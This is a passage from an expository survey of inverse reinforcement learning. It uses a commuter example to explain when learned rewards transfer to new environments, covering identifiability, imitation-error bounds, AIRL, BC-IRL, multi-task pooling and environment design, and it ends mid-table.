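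Under Reward 2 from the two-road example, the commuter accepts potholes worth −4 on the left road because the exit from B passes a bakery worth 5, for a total of 1. Assume the observer knows where the left and right roads lead, but not the third. If the third road has an immediate reward of 0 and leads to C, its total is 0 and she is right to avoid it. If it leads to B, its total is 5 and she should have taken it. The reward fits in only one of these cases, so it belongs only to the larger set. If the third road's immediate reward is −5, its total is −5 or 0, which is below the left road's total either way, so the reward belongs to both sets. The dividing line is −4, the same as the left road's immediate reward.

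This match follows from a general result. If the log contains only the trips of an expert who always makes the same choice in each state, the observer doesn't know where the other actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues proved that every reward in the smaller set then gives her chosen action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in that state. Reward 2 no longer qualifies, because it gives −4 to the left road and 0 to the right. The observer can be certain only of rewards under which the expert never takes a worse road to reach a better place. Lazzati and colleagues call this "a bitter lesson" and say it brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning. A second log can fix the problem if its driver, who doesn't have to be an expert, explores more and the untried roads turn out to lead somewhere different.

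To allow for sampling error, Lazzati and colleagues' main algorithm, PIRLO, shrinks the smaller set and widens the larger one until the true set lies between them with high probability. It can then sort proposed rewards into those that almost certainly fit, those that almost certainly don't, and those that can't be classified from the data. The researchers tried this on highway driving data. More trips along the same roads reduce the sampling error, but only data about new roads can close the gap that remains between the two sets.

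### From reward error to mistakes in the target

How much an uncertain reward matters in practice depends on how the machine uses it. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has a soft-optimal expert's data from a source environment and ordinary data, with no rewards recorded, from a target environment with different dynamics. The learner's error in the target has two parts: reward error, which comes from limited demonstrations in the source, and planning error, which comes from limited data about where actions lead in the target. For the commuter's machine, recordings of anyone driving in the new city would reduce the planning error but would not improve its estimate of how much she minds a toll.

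The natural method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so any misfit in the first stage means planning with a wrong reward. Hao and colleagues propose solving both stages together, which cancels the leading effect of that misfit but leaves the error in the estimated source dynamics.

Their guarantees require the source data to cover the target in a specific sense. For the joint method, coverage is measured by how often the target's optimal policy visits each state-action pair, divided by how often that pair appears in the source data. The largest of these ratios must be finite, and the source part of the bound on squared error grows with it. If the target's optimal policy always takes the third road and the commuter took it on 0.003% of mornings, the ratio at that junction is about 30,000. If she never took it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply. The two-stage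 method needs the source data to cover everything that appears in the target data, and the target data to cover the target's optimal policy.

These conditions are hard to check in advance because the target's optimal policy depends on the reward the learner is trying to find. The guarantees also improve slowly, since halving the regret bound takes sixteen times as much data in both environments.

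Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight possible treatments. They created the target by changing the dynamics, and gave the learner 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. The joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83 to 7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The source and target allowed the same transitions and differed only in how likely each one was, so the test doesn't show what happens when the target requires something the source data lack.

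Hao and colleagues also pick one reward by normalisation and measure all errors against it, so their guarantees don't cover the risk that the commuter has a different reward that fits equally well.

### Drifting off the expert's route

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly the errors of behaviour cloning can compound, even when the environment hasn't changed. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses wrongly in the states the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over H steps, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most:

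H²ε

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later states, it would be Hε, or 0.1. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound but only doubles Hε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple argument for the H² in the bound. The clone makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summed over the 100 steps, the expected loss is about 4.9, roughly half the bound.

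The best-known remedy is to ask the expert about the states where the clone ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a clone on the record.
2. The clone performs the task, and the algorithm records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
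3. The expert labels each of these states with the action she would have taken.
4. The algorithm adds the labels to all the earlier data and trains a new clone on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, it keeps the clone that performs best in validation.

The excess cost is then at most about uHε, where u is the largest cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the commuter can correct any wrong turn within a few junctions, u is small and the excess cost grows in proportion to the length of the trip. If a wrong turn puts her on a motorway with no exits, u can be as large as H, and the bound again grows with the square of the trip's length. Keeping ε small is also harder here, because it measures mistakes in the states the clones reached, including unfamiliar ones. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods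 at a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. Its main practical drawback is that it needs an expert available to label states on request.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* includes a proof that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in error with task length in the worst case, even if it can query an expert who always makes the same choice in each state. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) describes a more favorable result for DAgger, which avoids this quadratic growth when the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss.

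Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can often avoid the square too. They trained the clone with *log loss*, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the expert's actual choice. They then bounded the chance that it departs from the expert at any point in a trip, instead of its error rate per step. With n demonstrations and a finite collection Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, this chance is at most of the order of log|Π|/n. Even if the clone loses everything after its first departure, its expected loss is of the order of:

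H · log|Π| / n

The number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with H, the number of steps in the task, rather than with H². This result requires an expert who always makes the same choice in each state and a clone that uses one rule at every step. Foster and colleagues proved that questioning the expert brings no general improvement in that setting. The number can grow with H² if the clone has to learn a separate rule for each step, because what it learns about one step may not help with the next. It can also grow with H² if the expert's choices are random, because the loss after n demonstrations is then of the order of H/√n in the worst case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports a lower bound of the same order.

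In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't increase regret once they rescaled the rewards to account for length. But they think the instability other researchers have reported is probably real, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success when the machine is in control, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states it meets. Foster and colleagues' bound keeps the loss small by making departures from the expert rare, but it offers no guidance on what the clone should do if a closed road forces it to depart.

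### Planning a way back

A learner that has both a reward function and a simulator can deal with drift by planning, so it doesn't need a demonstration of how to recover from each wrong turn. The map shows which streets lead back to the commuter's usual route, and the demonstrations are good evidence that the route is worth returning to. The learner can also practise wrong turns in the simulator before it makes any on the road.

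Data from people who aren't experts can partly replace the simulator. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (2021) shows that a learner can build a model of the dynamics from such data and keep its error growing only linearly in H. The data need to be plentiful and to include the states and actions the expert visits, but they needn't cover the rest of the environment. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for inverse reinforcement learning, and describes full coverage as potentially redundant when the goal is to model the expert's behaviour. Both results are about performing well where the expert performed. In that setting, returning to her route is always a sensible aim, but it may not be after a permanent road closure.

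For recovery to work, the learned reward for unfamiliar streets only has to be low enough that staying there looks worse than going back, but even this can fail. A flexible reward model, such as a neural network, can assign misleading values to states that the demonstrations don't cover, which *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls *reward extrapolation error*. A clone reaches such states by accident, but a planner may head for them because the learned reward there is high.

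Their algorithm, CLARE, learns a model of the dynamics from a fixed set of expert data and a larger set of lower-quality data. It then alternates between updating the reward and improving the policy under the new reward. Each update raises the reward for well-supported states and actions in the data and lowers it for those that the current policy visits in the learned model. When the policy visits unsupported states, the reward there falls and nothing in the data raises it again, so the policy tends to move back towards states that the data support. In simulated robot-control tasks, CLARE outperformed earlier methods that learn from fixed data, especially when data were scarce.

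CLARE assigns low rewards to unfamiliar states as a precaution, so those rewards carry no information about the expert's preferences. A cautious learner like this would rate the third road poorly just because nobody in the data had driven it. With the left road closed, it would go right. It would give up 0.9 if the third road is the pleasant street and avoid a loss of 100 if that road leads through the ford. With the right road closed too, it would have to compare the third road with a lost day's work, and its rating of that road would come from the size of the penalty, not from anything the commuter did.

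## Experiments that test learned rewards outside the demonstrated situations

Researchers can't measure exactly how wrong a reward learned from a real commuter's trips is, because they don't know how much she really minds a toll. Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher writes the true reward function. The researcher trains a simulated expert on it, records the expert's behaviour, and gives the learning algorithm the record but not the reward. The researcher then changes the environment, trains a new policy on the learned reward, and scores that policy with the true reward to find its regret.

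### Moving the wall

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran some of the early tests of this kind. Their method, AIRL, trains two models against each other. A policy produces trips, and a classifier tries to tell them from the expert's. To score a step from state s to state s′, the classifier uses a function with a fixed form:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

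The two h terms have the same form as potential shaping and are meant to absorb it, leaving g as the reward to use in the new environment. Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a condition on how they link states. For the commuter, the first requirement means that she cares about places and not roads.

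The researchers' simplest test of AIRL used random environments with 16 states and four actions, in which one state carried all the reward. AIRL recovered that reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action instead learned how good each action was under the original dynamics. When they replaced the dynamics, AIRL's reward still produced the best policy, while the policy trained on the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random movement.

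In a second test, an agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers then moved the wall so that the agent had to go around the other side. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The other methods had learned to favour the old path, which was now blocked.

In the hardest test, the expert was a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl on the two remaining legs and scored 130, about 40% of the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot scored −59.

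A later retest was less favourable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) used the same kind of maze and separated two things that are easy to confuse, the policy that AIRL trains alongside its reward and a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward. These are the average scores, where closer to zero is better:

| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward, original maze | New policy, original maze | New policy, moved wall |
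|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The new policies failed even in the original maze, so the moved wall can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the learned reward is reasonable for the steps that AIRL's policy takes, but not for those that an untrained policy takes. A reward can therefore seem to work because the policy trained with it has stayed close to the expert's route.

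Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several other studies also found poor transfer. They attribute this to the reinforcement-learning algorithm used inside AIRL, and report that transfer improves significantly with one algorithm in the source environment and another in the target. The choice of algorithm may well explain some of the conflicting results. Their argument that the environment is rarely the obstacle is weaker, because it relies on a rank condition that they say guarantees the right reward. An environment where actions have no effect can satisfy that condition, even though behaviour there can't be used to infer which states the expert prefers.

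### Copying the expert's accidents

AIRL can interact with the expert's environment while it learns the reward. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner without that access. The learner is given how often the expert visited each state, but has to fit a reward using the dynamics of its own, different environment.

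Suppose a commuter always heads for the bridge, but on 10% of mornings it is closed and she ends up in a long queue for the ferry. If the learner is tested where the same bridge never closes, it can match her record only by choosing the ferry queue one morning in ten. The standard maximum-entropy method does this because it treats the queueing caused by closures as her preference.

Viano and colleagues proved that the resulting loss, compared with learning from an expert in the learner's own environment, is at most:

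γ · R_max · d / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and d is the largest difference in dynamics for any state and action, from 0 for identical dynamics to 2 for no overlap. If γ is 0.9, R_max is 1 and one action leads to a different state 5% of the time, d is 0.1 and the bound is 9. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only when the dynamics differ very little.

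The researchers then measured the loss in five grid environments. They varied how often moves failed to go as intended, from 0% to 20% for the expert and from 0% to 10% for the learner. The standard method performed worse as the gap between the two rates widened. The learner receives the expert's state occupancy directly, so a lack of recorded demonstrations doesn't explain the decline.

Their alternative method trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst available move. It performed better when the expert's environment was much noisier than the learner's, but was sometimes slightly worse when that environment had little noise, because it was too cautious. The main comparison used whichever opponent strength worked best, but a user without the true reward would have to choose it from a rough estimate of how much the dynamics differ.

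### Four paths to one goal

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, kept the dynamics fixed and changed where the agent started. Their simplest task was to reach the centre of an open square. Four demonstrations, one from each corner, formed an X. The maximum-entropy methods learned rewards that were high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent that started between two arms of the X got almost no indication of which way to go.

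These methods try to make the expert's trips score higher than the learner's, and they can do this by giving high reward only close to the recorded paths. BC-IRL instead adjusts a policy to earn more of the current reward, then measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states. It then works backwards through that adjustment to find the change in reward that would have brought the policy's actions closer to the expert's. Because the policy explores as it trains, the reward has to guide it from places the expert never visited. In the square, BC-IRL learned a smooth reward that rose towards the centre from every direction.

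When new policies started from places between the demonstrated paths, those trained on BC-IRL's reward finished at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL and 0.36 for an exact version of maximum entropy IRL. These averages are imprecise because each method had only three runs, and the standard errors were 0.78 for AIRL and 0.62 for maximum entropy. With three times as much training, AIRL's policy also got close to the goal, at 0.08. AIRL's reward was highest in roughly the right place, but an agent had to reach the goal by chance before it could learn to go there.

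In a more demanding test, a simulated robot arm had to reach targets inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides during reward learning. The hardest test enlarged the cube to 0.55-metre sides, so the original cube made up only about 5% of the volume. New policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on AIRL's reward. Behaviour cloning, which had no further training in the new setting, succeeded 35% of the time. AIRL's reward therefore had no advantage over behaviour cloning here, although it did much better in a cube with 0.4-metre sides, at 94% against 56%.

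Szot and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. In the hardest test, AIRL succeeded 42% of the time with five demonstrations and 38% with a hundred. BC-IRL's success rate rose from 69% to 76%, a change well within the variation between runs. The extra demonstrations had targets in the same small cube, so they covered few new situations.

BC-IRL's bowl-shaped reward is still a guess about the parts of the square that the demonstrations did not cover. The guess was right because the true task depended only on reaching the goal. If there had been a swamp between two of the demonstrated paths, the reward would have led the agent into it. Szot and colleagues also tested a version with an obstacle, where the average squared distance was 0.79 for BC-IRL and 0.83 for exact maximum entropy, which is no clear difference.

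### Borrowing from other drivers

When one expert's log covers only part of the environment, the problem Lazzati and colleagues analysed, other people's demonstrations can provide better evidence than a guess. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) learn from many agents who act in the same environment but have different rewards. Each agent's demonstrations have different gaps, so they can fill in for one another if the agents' preferences are related.

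Suppose the commuter has never been to junction D, where a toll road saves three minutes compared with the free road. Each driver has one weight for minutes saved and one for tolls paid. At D, a driver's log-odds of taking the toll road, meaning the logarithm of the odds, are:

3 × (weight on minutes) − 1 × (weight on tolls)

The commuter's choices at other junctions show that her weights are 1 and 2, and other drivers' choices at D show that the junction's numbers are 3 and −1. Her log-odds of taking the toll road at D are therefore 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1, so she would take it 73% of the time, although she never takes it in the logs.

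Tran and colleagues' method receives no information about minutes or tolls. It arranges the log-odds in a large table, with a row for each agent and a column for each state and action. It assumes that the table has *low rank*, meaning that k numbers per agent and k numbers per column are enough to reproduce it. The method finds the numbers that best explain all the recorded choices and converts them into rewards, using normalisation to pick one reward per agent. The step that needs the most computation runs only k times, however many agents there are.

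Low rank is an assumption about choices, and simple rewards don't guarantee it, because a driver's choice also depends on planning, which can combine a few preferences in complicated ways. Tran and colleagues varied k and found that accuracy declined gradually when k was too low and levelled off when k was higher than necessary.

Their guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient. To compute it, take every error in the table that is compatible with the low-rank assumption, and find the one that shows up least in the recorded states. Written as a formula, the coefficient is the smallest possible value of:

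Σ d(i, s) · ‖Δ(i, s)‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Δ is the error in the whole table, Δ(i, s) is the part of it for agent i in state s, and d(i, s) is the share of the data that comes from that agent in that state. If some compatible error appears only where there is no data, the coefficient is zero and the guarantee fails. If the coefficient is positive, regret shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, even if the best policy in the target takes an agent to states it never visited in the source. Hao and colleagues' guarantee for a single expert doesn't apply in that situation.

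Tran and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states in which one agent never visits the second state. The coefficient is at least 1/76, so enough data would still reveal both agents' rewards. However, the error bound is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so weak coverage can require a very large amount of data.

### Removing one kind of information

The number of drivers who use a junction can be a poor guide to how much their choices reveal. Suppose everyone who uses junction D has an employer who pays the tolls, so they give tolls zero weight. The choices of a thousand such drivers would reveal that the toll road saves time, but not that it has a toll. A learner that filled in zero for the missing toll would predict that the commuter takes the toll road 95% of the time instead of 73%. Observing a few drivers who pay their own tolls would be more useful than observing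 another thousand whose employers pay.

Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting data and refitting the model. In one set of states, they removed increasing numbers of observations from the agents who contributed the most information in one direction, such as sensitivity to tolls in the example. In a matched set, they removed the same number of observations without targeting those agents. In a third set, they removed none.

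Deleting more of the relevant agents' data steadily increased the error in the chosen direction. The extra error relative to the matched states was concentrated in that direction. Both sets of states lost the same number of observations, so sample size can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of large and small datasets, which usually also differ in variety.

### Rewards in states an agent never visited

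The main experiments used three simulated environments:

- In FourRooms, agents collect coloured objects on a grid and differ in which colours they value.
- In Highway, drivers differ in how they value speed, collisions, the gap to the car in front and lane changes.
- In RecSim, users choose among recommended items on four topics, and lose interest in a topic after five to eight clicks.

Tran and colleagues compared learned and true rewards in off-support states, which here means states that other agents visited but the agent in question did not. They used correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. These are the results with 128 agents and 500 recorded decisions from each:

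| Method | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, low-rank | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Four groups of similar agents | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| GenPQR, each agent separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

GenPQR, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), is the closest comparison because the pooled method extends it. GenPQR estimates an agent's policy and then converts that policy into a reward. IQ-Learn instead learns the long-run value of each action and calculates the reward from those values.

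Pooling helped most in RecSim. In FourRooms, even the best method's learned reward had a correlation of 0.53 with the true reward, so it accounted for only about 28% of the variation. Increasing the number of agents from 8 to 128 barely changed the pooled method's correlations, probably because eight agents already differed in all the ways that mattered.

More data from each agent partly made up for not pooling. In a separate experiment, the researchers increased the number of decisions per agent from 100 to 10,000. In Highway, the methods that treat agents separately nearly caught up, because enough ordinary driving gave each driver broad coverage. The gap persisted in FourRooms and RecSim, where states were missing for structural reasons. In RecSim, for example, a user who loves one topic keeps choosing it, so a longer log adds many clicks on that topic but few on others.

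The researchers used RecSim to test whether these errors lead to bad decisions. They made each user's favourite topic appear less often, which pushed users into states they had rarely or never reached before. They then trained policies on the learned rewards and expressed each policy's score as a percentage of the best possible. For every additional 0.1 of occupancy in off-support states, the score fell by 17.1 percentage points with IQ-Learn and by 17.6 with GenPQR. The pooled method showed no clear fall, with an estimated rise of 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

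### New states with familiar features

Tran and colleagues didn't report the same transfer test for FourRooms or Highway. In those environments, ordinary trajectories already exposed the features that mattered for reward, so plausible changes to the dynamics didn't shift the agent as cleanly into states outside the demonstrations. They also wanted to separate reward errors from planning errors, and they could compute plans exactly only in RecSim. The steep losses therefore come from RecSim, the environment of the three best suited to showing them.

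The finding points to a difference between covering states and covering features. If the commuter moves to a new town with the same kinds of road, every junction is new to her, but the weights learned from her old trips can still rank her routes. If a toll booth opens on her own street and her log contains no tolls, the learned weight on tolls is arbitrary. The lack of toll data is the more serious gap, even though it involves far fewer new states.

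A log that includes every feature may not be enough to identify a driver's weights, because features can occur together. Suppose every toll road in the log saves exactly three minutes. A driver with weights of 1 on minutes and 2 on tolls would take such a road 73% of the time, and so would a driver with weights of 2 and 5. On a new toll road that saves only two minutes, the first driver would take it half the time and the second 27% of the time. To tell these drivers apart, we need a log with toll roads that save different amounts of time.

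The learner also has to know, or work out, which features matter. Szot and colleagues' four demonstrations covered the distances from the corners to the centre of the square, but only along four lines that formed an X. If the reward had been a function of distance alone, the demonstrations would have covered it well. But the networks had access to the full position, so they could treat every point off the X as unrewarding. No method in Tran and colleagues' experiments received the relevant features, which may partly explain why off-support accuracy in FourRooms was modest even though the trajectories exposed what mattered.

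### Choosing where to look for errors

Knowing the true reward lets researchers measure error, but the result depends on where they measure it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true maze reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The paper compares Mirage with the true reward using a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores potential shaping. The distance was 0.00005 along the expert's routes, no greater than the estimated distance between the true reward and itself, but 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random movement. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze, against −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

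Testing everywhere has limits, because the same distance measure also evaluates rewards on steps that may be physically impossible, such as a jump across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) shows that a learned reward can give unreliable values for such steps, which distorts the comparison. It proposes a measure that uses the environment's dynamics to compare rewards on steps closer to those that can happen. A useful test therefore has to include the unfamiliar situations that a new policy could reach, which requires some knowledge of the target environment.

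The simulated experts are also easier to learn from than people. They pursue a fixed reward that the researcher wrote, and algorithms train them to pursue it well. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, each agent's reward combines only four features, and at least one other agent has visited every state used to test the learned rewards. Real commuters may change their minds, misjudge delays or care about something that matters to no other driver in the data. Tran and colleagues say that validation on real behavioural data remains open.

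These experiments are good evidence about causes because the researchers could remove one kind of information and measure the damage. The size of the damage is much less likely to carry over to other settings. For example, the fall of 17 points per 0.1 of off-support occupancy depends on how quickly RecSim's users tire of a topic and how strongly the researchers suppressed the users' favourites.

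## Ways to gather or use demonstrations so that the reward transfers

If more demonstrations of the same kind add little, a researcher can change what the expert demonstrates. For example, the researcher might set a commuter new tasks (such as trying a toll road), ask her to teach instead of simply driving to work, or move her to an environment where her behaviour would reveal more. Alternatively, the researcher can accept that the reward will stay uncertain and choose actions with that in mind. Both approaches eventually run into situations that nobody can arrange in advance, such as a flood that changes which streets the commuter drives through.

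### Setting the expert new tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person who faces a series of tasks. Her reward in each task has two parts. The machine is given the task reward, such as points for parallel parking, but not the preferences she brings to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

If the machine can set the commuter's tasks, it can find her preferences by binary search. Suppose she can either stay on a street or leave for a neutral place worth zero, and the street is worth −0.3 to her on a scale from −1 to 1. With no task reward, she leaves, so the street is worth at most 0. The machine then offers a task reward of 0.5 for staying, and she stays, so the street is worth at least −0.5. With a task reward of 0.25, she leaves, so the value is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each demonstration halves the range, and seven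 are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01.

This works even though the expert in the proof always takes the best action, because varying the bonus shows how strongly she prefers that action. Seven demonstrations are enough however many states there are, because the machine can search all the states at once. But one "demonstration" here covers her behaviour from every starting state, so a town with a hundred streets would need about a hundred trips for each demonstration. She also has to value the bonus exactly as the machine assumes.

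Usually the machine has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, including the worst possible one. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and if the policy falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows what she would have done. The machine keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around all the rewards it hasn't ruled out, and acts on the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine then fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The number of mistakes is at most:

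2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

Here d is the number of unknown reward values, one fewer than the number of states. With a tolerance of 0.1 in average reward per step, the bound is about 100 mistakes for four states and about 120,000 for 100 states. Amin and colleagues also proved that the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d.

The bound limits how often the machine errs, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine learns the reward. If every task is the same, the machine copies the first correction, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing else. When a flood comes, its first mistakes about deep water may happen in deep water, and the method relies on a person being there to notice. In the single-trip version of the method, the person has to start her correction from the state where the machine went wrong, because a trip from her front door might never pass through that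 state.

### Teaching instead of doing the job well

An expert who does her job as well as possible isn't always the best teacher. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Her best choice on her own turn is two staples, which are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is doing what is best on her turn will infer only that she prefers staples and will make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92 including hers. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51, which is about 4 more.

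By the same calculation, making one of each is her best choice if she values a paperclip between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who considered only her own turn would not make one of each unless she valued a paperclip at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task. In one example, a grid has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else, whereas an instructive path visits both. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's regret was lower after instructive paths than after expert ones. The robot learned best when it assumed that the person was moderately reliable, because random behaviour would carry no information about the reward, and perfect behaviour would be the same for many different rewards.

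The teacher in these simulations was an algorithm that knew the true reward and how the robot would interpret each path. A real commuter is unlikely to know how a learner will interpret her routes. If she detours over a toll bridge to show the learner that the bridge exists, and the learner treats the trip as ordinary driving, it will infer that she doesn't much mind tolls. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to give instructive demonstrations like this one, and they warn that inaccurate assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs.

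Teaching is also limited to what the teacher can show. Amin and colleagues point out that the cooperative model keeps the person and the robot in one environment, so part of the reward stays unidentified. The model does allow explanations and questions, so the commuter could tell the machine what to do in a flood, but only if the subject comes up.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations in two environments can identify a reward if the environments' dynamics differ in the right way. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposes choosing the environment where the current estimate of the reward is least useful for finding a good policy. For each candidate environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest regret, averaged over the rewards it still considers possible. It then asks for a demonstration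 in the environment where that lowest average regret is highest.

Suppose the learner considers rewards 1 and 2 from the two-road example equally likely. While the left road leads to B, going left is best under both rewards, so the expected regret is zero and another demonstration there has no value under this rule. Once the left road leads to C, the learner's best choice is to go right, with an expected regret of 0.5, so the rule selects the rerouted junction for a demonstration.

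Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried this in a maze with three goals and patches of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Their method added and moved obstacles, and it located all three goals and the lava after three mazes with two demonstrations in each. Three mazes with randomly placed obstacles did not reveal all the goals.

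They then tested harder tasks: a continuous maze and three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer). For each task, the learner received 50 demonstrations and faced ten test environments where it had never seen the expert. The researchers altered the walls in the maze, and gravity and body features for the robots. In these results, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the expert's:

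| Task | Environments chosen by the rule | Environments chosen at random | One environment | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

The rule beat learning from one environment in all four tasks, but the evidence that it beats a random choice is weaker. It scored higher than random choice in the maze and Swimmer, though by less than twice the standard error, and slightly lower in the other two tasks. In Swimmer, the cloned policy outperformed every learned reward. The same movements kept working after the changes to gravity and the body, so copying them was enough and avoided the errors of estimating a reward.

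The rule also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies the learner has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Choosing by information gain

Villin and colleagues use a different rule, which has a guarantee. Their learner has a fixed list of environments with known dynamics, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The rule depends on how much the expert's behaviour in an environment would change if her reward changed slightly. For example, her routes carry a lot of information about how much she minds tolls if a small change in that dislike would noticeably change them, and none if it would make no difference.

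The method works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, the expert demonstrates in each environment on the list in turn, and the learner repeats the cycle until its estimate of the reward is reliable.
2. The learner uses the estimate to work out how much information it has gathered about each aspect of the reward.
3. For each environment, it compares the information that a new demonstration would add with what it already has, and takes the aspect where the ratio is largest.
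4. The expert demonstrates in the environment with the largest ratio.
5. The learner fits the reward again to all the demonstrations, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the learner has 50 units of information about minutes and half a unit about tolls. A town that would add 5 units about minutes has a ratio of 5/50, or 0.1, and a town that would add 5 units about tolls has a ratio of 5/0.5, or 10, so the expert goes to the second town. The theory requires the warm-up because the information depends on the true reward, and the learner needs a rough estimate of that reward before the ratios mean much.

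After n rounds with m trips each, the regret in any target environment is at most of the following order, ignoring logarithmic factors:

d⋆ · d_U / (n · m) + g⊥ · B²

In the first term, d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a related number that also reflects randomness in the dynamics. This term shrinks in proportion to the total number of trips. A longer list affects only the warm-up, but it worsens the corresponding guarantee for cycling through the environments throughout.

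The second term is a bias. The factor g⊥ measures how strongly behaviour in the target depends on aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and B is the assumed limit on the size of the reward weights. Neither n nor m appears in the term, so more demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce it. If none of the listed towns floods, the commuter's attitude to deep water stays unknown even after a million trips. The only remedy is to add an environment with flooding, which requires somebody to think of floods and find a way to stage one. A driving simulator might help, but a person who knows she can't drown may not drive as she would in real water. More demonstrations also can't remove the extra error from a misspecified expert.

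### Results in a thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, or from just one of them, and then faced 1,000 environments that weren't on the list. In the uniformly diverse lists, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments. In the arbitrarily diverse lists, some environments were similar and others were isolated. The table gives the worst regret over the 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100:

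| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
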